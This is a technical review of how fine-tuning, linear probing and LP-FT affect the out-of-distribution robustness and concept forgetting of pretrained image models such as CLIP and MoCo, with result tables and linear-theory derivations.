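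To test the premise about good features, Kumar and colleagues repeated the Living-17 experiment with a checkpoint from MoCo-v1, an earlier version of the method, whose accuracy on ImageNet was 10% worse. Fine-tuning was now more accurate than linear probing on both ID images (96% against 92%) and OOD images (71% against 66%). With the worse features, the probe lost about 16 points of OOD accuracy and fine-tuning only about 7. Fine-tuning can partly correct poor features, whereas the probe has to use them as they are.

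They also tried two CLIP models on Living-17, which gives four pretrained extractors on the same task:

| Pretrained extractor | OOD, probed | OOD, fine-tuned | Probe's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v1 | 66 | 71 | −5 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 78.6 | 67.3 | 11.3 |
| MoCo-v2 ResNet-50 | 82.2 | 77.8 | 4.4 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 87.6 | 81.5 | 6.1 |

The table only partly supports Kumar and colleagues' conclusion that the gap grows as pretrained features improve. Fine-tuning does have the advantage when features are poor, but among the three better extractors, the one with the lowest probe accuracy has the largest gap. CLIP's ResNet-50 has the same architecture as MoCo-v2's and lower probe accuracy on this task, but its gap is more than twice as large. Something about CLIP pretraining other than feature quality, as measured by probing, seems to matter.

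*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports the opposite ranking, from a comparison of seven ways of fine-tuning over six training domains. Probing had the lowest OOD robustness, at 61%, and full fine-tuning the highest, at 73%. The domains include "real", "infograph" and "quickdraw", which are names of DomainNet domains, so the result seems to directly contradict the 24-point lead for probing in the table of ten shifts.

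Different pretrained features could explain the conflicting results. Kumar and colleagues chose CLIP for DomainNet because pretraining on ImageNet alone gives low accuracy there, and they did not necessarily expect probing to beat fine-tuning with weaker features. They also used a cleaned, 40-class version of DomainNet and trained only on sketches. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* reports that models trained on "real" images, the domain closest to the pretraining data, had lower OOD robustness (64%) than models trained on infographics (73%) or quick drawings (72%). This would be expected if the pretrained features suit photographs better than drawings, because training only on photographs would not adapt them to drawings. This explanation is plausible but unproven, and the 2025 result is a good reason not to treat probing as the safe choice for every shift.

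A linear probe takes little compute to train, but its ID accuracy is an unreliable guide to whether probing or fine-tuning will do better on shifted data. On FMoW, the probe reached only 49.1% on ID images but still beat fine-tuning on the shifted ones.

### Choosing the checkpoint with OOD labels

Fine-tuning may produce a good model partway through and then continue for too long. To test this, Kumar and colleagues chose the learning rate and stopping point for fine-tuning by OOD test accuracy, and chose the strength of the probe's penalty the same way. An ordinary user could not do this, but it shows the most that better choices could achieve within the range of settings they tried.

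Average OOD accuracy rose from 59.3% to 61.3% for fine-tuning and from 66.2% to 67.1% for linear probing. Most of the gap between them remained, as the theory predicts, but results varied widely between datasets. On FMoW, fine-tuning gained 8 points and overtook probing, 40.2% to 37.1%. On STL, it nearly matched probing, with 86.0% against 86.5%. On DomainNet, it improved from 55.5% to 59.4% but was still 20 points behind.

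Fine-tuning's four ImageNet scores changed by less than a tenth of a point. With only three runs to choose from, the best one on ID images may also have been the best one on shifted images. On the other six test sets, the average gap shrank from 4.8 points to 2.9, so the choice of checkpoint accounts for a fair part of the loss on some datasets. The stronger claim, that fine-tuning does not match probing at any point in training, fails on FMoW unless FMoW's features count as "not good". Kumar and colleagues suspect that they are not, citing the low ID accuracy.

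### How far the features move

Feature distortion should also leave a trace in the features themselves, with those of ID images changing more than those of OOD images. For each held-out image, Kumar and colleagues measured the Euclidean distance between its features before and after fine-tuning:

‖g_B(x) − g_B₀(x)‖.

On Living-17 the average distance was 0.0188 for ID images and 0.0167 for OOD images, each give or take 0.0001.

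The difference is small but well outside the margin of error. OOD features moved 89% as far as ID features. In the linear model, the features of an input orthogonal to the training data don't move at all, but real images are never so cleanly separated. A polar bear shares its outline, fur and snout with the black bears in the training set, so most of the changes fine-tuning makes to one's features also apply to the other's. A small gap is therefore compatible with the theory, but also with many others, since we would expect almost any network to change most on data like its training data.

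Distance also doesn't measure direction. Suppose the features of ID images move towards the head's vector for "bear", and those of OOD images move equally far at right angles to every vector in the head. The distances are the same, but only the ID images get new scores. A large difference in distance could also be harmless if the extra movement were entirely in directions the head ignores. Kumar and colleagues also did not divide the distances by the length of the original features. If OOD images had shorter feature vectors before fine-tuning, the same percentage change in both groups would produce a gap like the one they found.

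Results on the other datasets are mixed. ID features moved 17% further than OOD features on Entity-30 and 30% further on DomainNet, but on FMoW the OOD features moved further, 0.0562 against 0.0487. Kumar and colleagues report that the prediction held in nine of ten cases, but half of those ten are runs of LP-FT. For ordinary fine-tuning, it held on four of five datasets. The size of the gap doesn't closely match the loss of accuracy. Entity-30 had a wider gap than Living-17 but lost less accuracy. On FMoW, linear probing beat fine-tuning even though ID features moved less than OOD features, so something other than this kind of distortion must have held fine-tuning back.

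Changing the training procedure tests the mechanism more directly. In the linear model, features distort less when the head learns faster than the extractor. Kumar and colleagues multiplied the head's learning rate by ten on Living-17, and OOD accuracy rose from 77.7% to 80.4%. LP-FT, which starts from a trained head, did better still. These results are stronger evidence for distortion than feature distances, which are weak evidence on their own, because they don't depend on how one measures movement in feature space.

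### Effective robustness during fine-tuning

CLIP can also classify images zero-shot, without further training. Kumar and colleagues cite the 2021 CLIP paper among the works showing that adapting a model lightly, or only through prompts, improves out-of-distribution performance.

In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) tracked effective robustness, the accuracy on shifted data beyond what accuracy on reference data predicts, during training. Very few models have any, but they found that models pretrained on larger datasets have it during fine-tuning and lose it by the time training converges. Effective robustness increased with the size, diversity and difficulty of the data. The models that had it also correctly classified 10% of the examples that every other model in the comparison got wrong.

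According to Kumar and colleagues, in-distribution accuracy in that paper keeps rising while out-of-distribution accuracy levels off, so effective robustness can vanish without any fall in accuracy on shifted images.

A worse model can also score higher on effective robustness. Kumar and colleagues point out that if two methods have the same OOD accuracy, the one with lower ID accuracy has more effective robustness but is clearly the worse choice. Effective robustness is useful for testing whether a method does more than improve accuracy in general. Accuracy before and after fine-tuning is easier to interpret when the question is whether fine-tuning has left a user worse off.

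### CLIP on the ImageNet variants

*The Geometry of Robustness* (Chopra, Halbe and colleagues, 2026) compared the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet. Accuracy rose from 68.4% to 81.3% on ImageNet and from 61.9% to 70.6% on ImageNet-V2. But it fell from 77.6% to 65.6% on the renditions in ImageNet-R, from 50.1% to 36.6% on ImageNet-A, and from 48.3% to 45.1% on ImageNet-Sketch.

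Even on ImageNet-V2, accuracy rose by less than the 13 points gained on ImageNet, so the gap between the two scores grew from 6 points to 11. Accuracy on ImageNet-A may have fallen partly because its photographs were chosen for being ones that ImageNet classifiers got wrong. If fine-tuning on ImageNet makes CLIP rely on some of the same cues as those classifiers, it will start making some of the same mistakes.

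*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) lists another fine-tuned version of the same ViT-B/16, with figures taken from an earlier paper. Kumar and colleagues' ImageNet model is a third.

| CLIP ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | R | A | Mean of the four shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot (Chopra and colleagues) | 68.4 | 61.9 | 48.3 | 77.6 | 50.1 | 59.5 |
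| Fine-tuned (Morelli and colleagues) | 81.3 | 71.7 | 49.1 | 71.3 | 44.5 | 59.1 |
| Fine-tuned (Chopra and colleagues) | 81.3 | 70.6 | 45.1 | 65.6 | 36.6 | 54.5 |
| Fine-tuned (Kumar and colleagues) | 81.7 | 71.5 | 40.5 | 52.4 | 27.8 | 48.1 |
| Probed (Kumar and colleagues) | 79.7 | 69.7 | 46.4 | 70.6 | 45.7 | 58.1 |

The three fine-tuned models are within half a point of each other on ImageNet, so in-distribution accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer one. They are within about a point of each other on ImageNet-V2 but 19 points apart on ImageNet-R.

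Accuracy consistently falls on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, but the size of the loss depends heavily on how the model is fine-tuned. Kumar and colleagues started from a random head, which is the damaging choice according to their own theory. The lowest learning rate they tried for plain fine-tuning on ImageNet was 0.0001, and they used lower rates only for LP-FT. Their 18-point gap on ImageNet-R is therefore best read as the result of one recipe. The fine-tuned version that Morelli and colleagues list scores slightly higher on ImageNet-R than Kumar and colleagues' probe, though differences in scoring between papers could easily explain a gap that small.

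The probe also falls below the zero-shot model on three of the four shifts, by 7 points on ImageNet-R. It uses CLIP's original features, so feature distortion cannot be the reason. The difference is in the head, which is trained on ImageNet photographs instead of being built from text. Some of the accuracy a fine-tuned model loses relative to zero-shot CLIP could therefore have been lost even with the extractor frozen.

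The two 2026 papers report similar zero-shot accuracy, as expected, because both used OpenAI's original CLIP encoders. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence about encoders trained on other data. The amount of pretraining may matter. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, Hwang and Cheung (2024) found that the loss grew with pretraining scale in CLIP models but not in the supervised models they tested.

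### What an average over shifts can hide

The fine-tuned model that Morelli and colleagues list scored 9.8 points higher than zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet-V2, but 6.4 points lower on ImageNet-R and 5.5 lower on ImageNet-A. These changes largely cancel in the mean over the four shifts, which is 59.1% for the fine-tuned model and 59.5% for zero-shot CLIP. The mean alone therefore understates how much fine-tuning affected robustness.

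The same thing happens with the smaller ViT-B/32. Chopra and colleagues average its accuracy on ImageNet-V2, Sketch and R, and the mean rises slightly, from 55.6% to 56.0%, because gains of 7.3 points on V2 and 1.9 on Sketch outweigh a loss of 8.0 on R. They report ImageNet-A separately, where accuracy falls from 32.7% to 22.5%. Including it in the average turns the gain of 0.4 points into a loss of 2.3.

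The cancellation has a systematic cause. ImageNet-V2 is so close to ImageNet that accuracy on it mostly follows ID accuracy, which fine-tuning improves. Accuracy on very different images gains less from the new training and suffers more from the distortion of the pretrained features. The average therefore depends on how many datasets of each kind the benchmark contains. Adding another near-copy of ImageNet would make fine-tuning look better, while adding another set like ImageNet-A would make it look worse.

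An average that combines accuracy under shift with zero-shot accuracy on other classes can hide a change in either. In Chopra and colleagues' results, fine-tuning ViT-B/16 raises the overall OOD score from 63.8% to 66.0%, but lowers the mean over V2, Sketch and R from 62.6% to 60.4%. The overall score also counts eight datasets with other classes, such as flowers and aircraft, on which they report a gain for ViT-B/16 and a loss for ViT-B/32.

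The choice of task also matters, because CLIP is unusually good at the ImageNet variants before any fine-tuning. Morelli and colleagues include two tasks where it starts out weaker. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, fine-tuning raised macro F1 on shifted data from 11.0 to 35.6. Macro F1 combines precision and recall and gives every class equal weight. On FMoW, accuracy on the worst-scoring group of shifted images rose from 18.7% to 40.2%. The fine-tuned iWildCam model still scored much lower on shifted data than on ID data (35.6 against 47.2), while the zero-shot model had scored slightly higher on the shifted data.

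## Linear probing before fine-tuning

In the linear theory, fine-tuning does damage because the head starts far from the right one and the features change while it catches up. Kumar and colleagues therefore suggest fitting the head first. Their procedure, LP-FT, has two stages:

1. Freeze the extractor and train a head on the labelled images, as in linear probing.
2. Unfreeze the extractor and run full fine-tuning, starting from the pretrained extractor weights B_0 and the probed head.

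Other researchers had used linear probing followed by fine-tuning as a rule of thumb, but not to improve accuracy on shifted data. The probing step adds hardly any computing because it trains only the head. On ImageNet, Kumar and colleagues compared ten epochs of fine-tuning with five epochs of probing followed by five of fine-tuning.

### What a fitted head changes

The features change at the rate dB/dt = −2v rᵀX. This rate has the training errors r as a factor, as does the rate for the head, so if the head already fits the training data, r is zero and neither layer receives a gradient. In the two-dimensional example, a head that starts at v = 1 already predicts the training target of 0.8, so neither the features nor the head changes.

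Proposition 3.7, which covers any number of dimensions, assumes that the pretrained features are perfect up to a rotation and that neither cos θ_max(R_0, S) nor cos θ_max(R_0, S⊥) is zero. The probing loss then has a single minimum, at the correct head, and gradient flow converges to it. Throughout fine-tuning, the OOD error stays at zero if training starts from that head and is positive if it starts from a Gaussian random head.

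The proposition covers only perfect features, where linear probing alone already has zero OOD error and fine-tuning afterward changes nothing. We therefore learn little from it about the fine-tuning stage. Kumar and colleagues call it a first-cut result, and they could not prove an upper bound on LP-FT's error for imperfect features.

A three-dimensional example illustrates that harder case. Suppose the true rule is w∗ = (0.6, 0.48, 0.64) and pretraining swapped its first two entries, giving B_0 = (0.48, 0.6, 0.64). The training inputs are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the OOD input is (0, 0, 1).

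| | Training input 1 | Training input 2 | OOD input |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Probing | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Fine-tuning from v = 0 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| LP-FT | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.63 |

No single head can fit both training inputs, so linear probing gives a compromise value of v = 0.976. Fine-tuning from there corrects the first two features while the head rises only to 0.985. Fine-tuning from zero also corrects them, but its head stops at 0.727, which is much too small for the third feature. In both runs, training changes the features of the training inputs but not those of the OOD input. LP-FT does little harm because its head needs to change only slightly.

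The example favors LP-FT because the pretraining error lies entirely in directions that the training data cover. If the third number in B_0 had been wrong, neither stage could have corrected it.

### Results on the ten shifts

Linear probing before fine-tuning (LP-FT) had the highest average accuracy in Kumar and colleagues' experiments. On in-distribution images, it averaged 85.7%, compared with 85.1% for fine-tuning alone and 82.9% for linear probing alone. On the ten shifted test sets, it averaged 68.9%, compared with 59.3% for fine-tuning and 66.2% for linear probing.

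| Shifted test data | LP-FT | Lead over fine-tuning | Lead over probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, other styles | 80.7 | 25.2 | 1.0 |
| STL | 90.7 | 8.3 | 5.6 |
| Living-17, other members | 82.6 | 4.8 | 0.4 |
| FMoW, Africa and Europe | 36.8 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| Entity-30, other members | 62.3 | 1.6 | −0.9 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 93.5 | 1.2 | 10.8 |
| Four ImageNet variants, mean | about 60.5 | about 12.5 | about 2.5 |

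(The last row follows from the other six scores and the average over all ten.)

LP-FT beat fine-tuning on all six individually listed test sets, including CIFAR-10.1, where fine-tuning had easily beaten probing. Its lead over probing was less consistent. About 60% of that lead came from the two tests of models trained on CIFAR-10, while on Living-17, FMoW, Entity-30 and DomainNet the two methods were within about a point of each other. On those four, LP-FT mostly recovered the OOD accuracy that a probe would have had, but it also did better on ID images.

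FMoW was the exception on ID images. LP-FT reached 51.8%, between probing's 49.1% and fine-tuning's 56.5%. Kumar and colleagues again suspect weak pretrained features.

Higher in-distribution accuracy does not explain LP-FT's gains on shifted data. When Kumar and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 checkpoints where both methods had 97.2% in-distribution accuracy, LP-FT scored 90.2% on STL and fine-tuning scored 81.8%.

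When Kumar and colleagues replaced MoCo-v2 with CLIP models on Living-17, LP-FT had slightly lower OOD accuracy than probing. It reached 77.0% with CLIP's ResNet-50 and 86.1% with the ViT-B/16, in each case about 1.5 points below probing but well above fine-tuning. LP-FT beat probing with CLIP models on DomainNet and the ImageNet variants, so this is not a general effect of CLIP pretraining. In the Living-17 runs, however, the fine-tuning stage still lowered OOD accuracy somewhat, possibly in part because training went on too long. When Kumar and colleagues chose the ViT checkpoint by OOD accuracy, LP-FT reached 87.9% and probing 88.3%, a difference within the margin of error.

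### Does LP-FT work by protecting the features?

If the explanation is right, features should change less in LP-FT than in fine-tuning. On Living-17, the average distance features moved was nearly 20 times smaller in LP-FT, falling from 0.0188 to 0.0011 for ID images and from 0.0167 to 0.0009 for OOD images. The reduction was about 30-fold on CIFAR-10, 100-fold on Entity-30 and over 1,000-fold on DomainNet, but only about ninefold on FMoW.

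LP-FT makes the distortion smaller but no more uniform, as in the three-dimensional example. On Living-17, OOD features still moved less than ID features, and the proportional gap was slightly larger than with fine-tuning alone.

Lower learning rates, as well as the fitted head, may explain the smaller change under LP-FT. Kumar and colleagues chose learning rates by ID accuracy, and the best ones for LP-FT tended to be lower. On ImageNet, they searched rates ten times lower for the second stage of LP-FT than for ordinary fine-tuning. Lower rates usually produce smaller changes with any head, so the distances do not isolate the head's effect.

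More recent evidence comes from federated learning, where several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data, and each can then fine-tune it on its own data. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) compares full fine-tuning with LP-FT on DomainNet and Digit5. It uses data from all the organisations to measure how far each fine-tuned model's features move from the shared model's. Full fine-tuning distorted the features severely and lost much of its accuracy across the organisations' data, while LP-FT distorted them less and kept its accuracy stable. LP-FT was also more accurate across all the organisations when the two methods had equal loss on an organisation's own data, so its advantage does not come from fitting the local data less closely. Less distortion again went with better accuracy, but the comparison did not vary distortion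 independently of the training method.

### The size of the head

Kumar and colleagues' theory assumes linear layers and squared error. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024) analyses deep classifiers with the neural tangent kernel (NTK). The analysis approximates the network as linear in its weights near their starting values. The kernel Θ(x, x_i) describes how strongly a gradient step on training example x_i changes the class scores of another input x.

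Let V_0 be the head at the start of fine-tuning, with one row per class, and g_0 the starting extractor. Let J(x) hold the derivatives of the features of x with respect to the extractor's weights. The kernel splits into two parts, Θ = P + F:

P(x, x_i) = (g_0(x)·g_0(x_i) + 1) I

F(x, x_i) = V_0 J(x) J(x_i)ᵀ V_0ᵀ

P is the effect of changing the head, which also occurs in probing, and I is the identity matrix. F is the effect of changing the features. For each training example, let δ_i be the correct label, written as a 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, minus the predicted probabilities. After one step with learning rate η,

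change in scores = η Σ_i (P(x, x_i) + F(x, x_i)) δ_i

change in features = η Σ_i J(x) J(x_i)ᵀ V_0ᵀ δ_i.

A good head makes δ_i small, which reduces both changes. This extends Kumar and colleagues' explanation to a general network. The size of the head also matters, because V_0 appears once in the feature equation and twice in F. If the head is three times as large, a step moves the features three times as far but changes the scores nine times as much through F, so the same change in scores needs only a third of the change in features. At a fixed learning rate, however, a larger head would change the features more at each step, so the argument also depends on the lower learning rates that people typically use for LP-FT.

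Linear probing greatly increases the head's norm, the overall size of its weights. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, keeps falling as a classifier becomes more confident about examples it already gets right, and a larger head norm raises that confidence. Full fine-tuning can also raise it by changing the feature extractor, but probing trains only the head. On CommitmentBank, a small text dataset, Tomihari and Sato found that probing raised the head's norm from 0.95 to 24.8, whereas it was 0.96 after full fine-tuning.

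F was about 520 times larger after probing. Exact quadratic dependence on the head's norm would have made it 680 times larger, so the quadratic dependence is roughly right. F accounted for 20% of the change in scores in ordinary fine-tuning and practically all of it in LP-FT, even though the features move less after probing. A short distance in feature space therefore doesn't prove that the extractor's changes are unimportant.

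Tomihari and Sato also rescaled the head before fine-tuning and found that larger heads almost always led to smaller feature changes, whether the head was random or probed. LP-FT still changed the features less than ordinary fine-tuning did, especially with large heads, so the head's fit and size both seem to matter.

A head with large weights worsens calibration, the match between a model's predicted probabilities and how often it is right. A model that gives 99% probability to answers that are right only 80% of the time is overconfident. Temperature scaling corrects this by dividing every score by a number T, fitted on validation data. This has the same effect as shrinking the head and doesn't change the predicted class.

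On RTE, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the average calibration error was similar for fine-tuning (21.2%) and LP-FT (21.7%), but the worst error across the range of probabilities was higher for LP-FT (64% compared with 53%). Temperature scaling reduced the average errors to 5.1% for fine-tuning and 5.5% for LP-FT, and the worst errors to 26% and 14%. Overconfidence after LP-FT is therefore easy to correct on data like the validation set, but a temperature fitted there may not suit shifted data.

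These experiments used RoBERTa, a language model, on 13 text datasets, so the measured norms and kernel shares may not hold for vision models. The equations also cover only a single pass of gradient descent near the starting weights, so they describe the early stage of fine-tuning better than its final result.

### How long to train the head

If a small δ_i and a large head both protect the features, training the head for longer should protect them more. That isn't always desirable. Ren, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *How to prepare your task head for finetuning*, start from the more common situation in which the pretrained features are useful but could be better for the new task. They call the average length of δ_i at the start of fine-tuning the "energy" and derive an approximate bound:

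average change in features ≤ c · (average length of δ_i), for some constant c.

With ten classes, a head that gives each class 10% probability has an energy of about 0.95. If a probe raises the probability of the right class to 95% and spreads the rest evenly, the energy falls to about 0.05, and the upper limit on feature change falls to about an eighteenth of its earlier value. Ren and colleagues call this limit loose, but in their experiments lower energy did go with less feature change.

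They distinguish three cases by how long the head trains before fine-tuning:

- With no probing or very little, the head is still turning rapidly when fine-tuning starts, and it pushes the features in inconsistent directions. This suits features that are too specific to the pretraining data.
- With moderate probing, the features mostly grow longer and keep roughly the same direction. Classes that overlapped can separate without a complete rearrangement of the features.
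- With probing to convergence, the features hardly change, which is ideal only if they were already right for the task.

One test used seven copies of a small network, each trained with a different amount of linear probing before fine-tuning. Each copy's feature extractor was then paired with every copy's head, making 49 combinations. Extractors that started with almost no probing worked badly with the other copies' heads. Those that started with moderate or long probing worked nearly as well with each other's heads as with their own, so their features had stayed similar.

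For a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on STL, validation accuracy was highest when probing stopped before the head had converged. Ren and colleagues recommend trying several probing lengths and choosing the one with the highest validation accuracy. But validation images come from the same distribution as the fine-tuning data, so this method favours feature changes that help on that distribution and could lead to a shorter probing stage than would be best for images from a different one.

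They also point out that energy rarely reaches zero in practice, because a linear head often cannot classify all the training images correctly, and even when it can, its probabilities are never exactly 1. The case in Proposition 3.7, where the second stage does nothing, is therefore unlikely to occur with real images.

### When pretraining missed a feature

A probe's remaining errors can be small and scattered, or they can come from something that the features lack altogether. Boursier and Flammarion study the second possibility. In their setting the labels are a sum of m + 1 ReLU features,

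y = Σ_j max(0, w_j∗·x), with j from 1 to m + 1.

The network starts with all of these but the last, and has only a tiny unit in its place.

A probe has to do without the missing feature, so it uses the old ones to make up for it. All the features are positive on average, so increasing the weights of the old ones covers part of the shortfall. For orthonormal features and unlimited data, we can work out the probed weights from the formulas in Boursier and Flammarion's proof. Leaving aside the tiny unit, every old feature gets the weight

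1 + 1/(m + π − 1)

instead of the correct weight of 1. With m = 20, this is 1.045. The larger weights remove about 29% of the squared error that the missing feature causes. The other 71% remains when the second stage begins, so the gradient is far from zero.

As the network learns the new feature, the old weights have to come back down to 1. In ordinary fine-tuning the head and the features learn at the same rate, so the features change while the head readjusts. Boursier and Flammarion therefore conclude that LP-FT only delays distortion. In their simulation, LP-FT's test loss was lowest at epoch 160, before the network had properly learned the new feature. By epoch 5,000 the network had partly learned it, but the test loss had risen, and the old features were about as distorted as after full fine-tuning. Predictions suffered even when the features had changed very little, with a cosine similarity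 of about 99.7% to the originals.

Two-timescale fine-tuning avoids this by letting the head learn much faster than the features throughout training. In the simulation, the learning rates were 0.01 for the head and 0.00001 for the features. In the theoretical limit of an infinite ratio, the head is always the least-squares fit for the current features. Training then starts from the same probed head as LP-FT, but in effect it repeats the probing after every small change to the features. The old head weights can return to 1 as soon as the new unit contributes its share, without distorting the old features.

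The slow learning rate also applies to the new unit, but that unit can turn faster than the old ones because its weight vector is much shorter. In this limit, each unit's weight vector keeps its length and only changes direction, at a rate proportional to 1/length². The old vectors in the simulation were about 22 long and the new one about 0.022, so this factor was a million times larger for the new unit. It could turn towards the missing feature before the others had moved noticeably. An L2 penalty that pulled the hidden weights towards their pretrained values also kept distortion low. Both methods needed many more epochs than LP-FT to reach their best test loss.

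Boursier and Flammarion set the old features by hand in this simulation. When they pretrained a network instead, LP-FT still distorted the features, but less than full fine-tuning did. The finding that LP-FT offers almost no protection therefore depends partly on starting from idealised features.

### Where a probed head helps

Kumar and colleagues' results on Living-17 seem to give the opposite ranking. LP-FT reached 82.6% OOD accuracy, compared with 80.4% for a tenfold learning rate on the head and 80.0% for L2 regularization towards the pretrained weights. But MoCo-v2 was pretrained on ImageNet, the source of Living-17's images, and a probe already classified 96.5% of the ID images correctly, so there was probably no large missing feature to learn. The head's learning rate was also only ten times that of the features, rather than a thousand times, and training stopped at the best ID accuracy.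 LP-FT also did well early in Boursier and Flammarion's simulation.

A good starting head should therefore help most when the pretrained features already separate the classes and need only small corrections. It should help less when the task depends on something pretraining missed, especially as training continues. FMoW may be such a task. Its linear probe classified only about half of the ID images correctly. On those images, LP-FT improved on the probe's accuracy by less than 3 points, while full fine-tuning improved on it by more than 7.

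The probe's training error helps predict how much the second stage will change the model. If the error is near zero, the change will be small and LP-FT will behave much like probing. If it is large, the features will tend to change more, and a reasonable alternative is to keep the head's learning rate well above the extractor's, although the evidence for very large ratios comes from two-layer networks. However, training error does not measure the quality of features that matter only for shifted images. If those features are wrong in the pretrained model, they will still be wrong after LP-FT, as with probing.

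## Loss of recognition on other tasks after fine-tuning on one

OOD tests change the images but keep the classes fixed, so they don't measure whether a fine-tuned model can still recognise other classes. Mukhoti and colleagues found that fine-tuning CLIP on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, made it much worse at recognising animals, textures and cars. A linear probe for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 reached 79.6% accuracy on the pretrained features but only 55.5% on the fine-tuned ones.

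### Two measures of what remains

Researchers estimate an image-text model's zero-shot breadth by picking a list of datasets outside the fine-tuning task and averaging the model's zero-shot accuracy over them. For a single dataset D, the change is

Δ_ZS(D) = (zero-shot accuracy on D after fine-tuning) − (zero-shot accuracy on D before).

Δ_LP is the same difference for linear probes trained on D's labels. A negative value means concept forgetting, as in the example above, where Δ_LP is 55.5 − 79.6 = −24.1 points. A positive value means that fine-tuning on one task made the features more useful for another.

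A negative Δ_LP means that the classes in D have become harder for a linear classifier to separate, even when it is trained on labels for them. A more powerful classifier might still be able to separate them.

Δ_LP is also insensitive on easy datasets. A probe on CLIP's pretrained features classifies 98.65% of MNIST's handwritten digits correctly. When Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on eight other small datasets, probe accuracy on MNIST never fell by more than 1.3 points, while the change in zero-shot accuracy ranged from −14 to +38 points.

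Neither measure can replace a test on shifted images. Chopra and colleagues' fine-tuned ViT-B/16 got worse on ImageNet-R but better, on average, on datasets with other classes.

### When nobody has the old test set

A network trained on a second task can lose its ability at the first, a long-known problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhai, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained a small convolutional network, ResNet-18, on half the classes of a dataset for 100 epochs and then on the other half for another 100. Accuracy on the first half's training images quickly fell to zero on all four datasets they tried. They could measure this loss directly because they knew what the network had learned first.

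Any test of CLIP covers only a sample of what the model could recognise before fine-tuning, because its image-text pairs have no list of classes and outside researchers often have no access to a model's pretraining data. Mukhoti and colleagues say that concept forgetting is close to catastrophic forgetting, and that it has a separate name mainly because it can't be measured as fully.

Replaying old training data can prevent catastrophic forgetting of the tasks in those data without protecting the rest of what a model has learned. Mukhoti and colleagues trained CLIP on SVHN, then added CIFAR-10, then the aerial scenes of RESISC45, each time retraining on all the data so far. Probe accuracy on SVHN and CIFAR-10 ended within 0.1 points of its earlier best, but average probe accuracy on six datasets outside the sequence ended 4.7 points below its earlier best.

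### Ten fine-tuning tasks

For their main benchmark, Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32 on each of ten datasets, then trained linear probes on the others. Ordinary fine-tuning started from a head made of CLIP's text vectors and used cross-entropy loss. Every run used a learning rate of 0.00001 and batches of 128 images. Training lasted 10 to 76 epochs, with the most for the smallest dataset.

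For each of the nine models fine-tuned on a task other than ImageNet, the average Δ_LP covers the eight datasets that remain after excluding ImageNet and the model's own fine-tuning dataset. For the model fine-tuned on ImageNet, the average covers seven datasets. It leaves out CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 because ImageNet includes all their classes. The table also gives each model's zero-shot gain on the task it was fine-tuned on, and the average Δ_ZS, calculated from the published scores for each dataset.

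| Fine-tuned on | Zero-shot gain on that task | Average Δ_LP on the others | Average Δ_ZS on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 24.6 | −1.0 | −8.6 |
| ImageNet | – | −1.3 | – |
| Stanford Cars | 18.2 | −1.6 | −4.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.3 | −1.6 | −13.9 |
| DTD (textures) | 31.9 | −3.0 | −11.4 |
| RESISC45 (aerial scenes) | 35.1 | −3.8 | −10.7 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 52.4 | −5.7 | −14.9 |
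| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 66.1 | −5.9 | −23.9 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 51.3 | −8.8 | −28.8 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 65.6 | −11.1 | −23.4 |

All ten averages of Δ_LP are negative. Excluding ImageNet, probe accuracy fell in 60 of the 72 pairs of fine-tuning task and test dataset. The experiment has only one run for each combination of task and method, so small differences, such as those among the first four rows, mean little, but the tenfold difference between CIFAR-100 and SVHN is far too large to dismiss for that reason.

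Zero-shot accuracy fell further than probe accuracy in every row where both are available. After fine-tuning on either CIFAR dataset, the average fall was about nine times as large for zero-shot accuracy as for probe accuracy. For CIFAR-10, much of the difference comes from Stanford Cars, where zero-shot accuracy dropped by 46 points and probe accuracy by 5.7. CIFAR-10 has one label for all cars, "automobile", so fine-tuning on it doesn't train the model to distinguish between different cars. That may explain why accuracy fell so much more on Cars than on the other datasets.

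### Why some tasks do more damage

The amount of training doesn't explain the ranking. Ten epochs on ImageNet take about 100,000 updates, while twelve epochs on EuroSAT take about 1,800, yet EuroSAT did over four times as much damage. The number of classes doesn't explain it either, since CIFAR-10, EuroSAT, MNIST and SVHN all have ten.

The kind of image seems to matter more. The four most harmful datasets contain satellite images, traffic signs and digits, whereas ImageNet and the two CIFAR datasets contain many kinds of everyday objects. Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset does nothing to preserve the features used to recognize other images. But Stanford Cars is also narrow, containing only cars, and fine-tuning on it did little harm.

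CLIP already recognized cars fairly well before fine-tuning, which suggests another explanation, that the damage depends on how poorly the pretrained model fits the task. Across the nine tasks with both figures, the damage has a rank correlation of 0.85 with the gain over zero-shot accuracy on the fine-tuning task. A large gain means that the text-derived head and the pretrained features initially matched the task poorly, so training errors were large at first. In the theories of Kumar and colleagues and of Ren and colleagues, large initial errors lead to large changes in the features.

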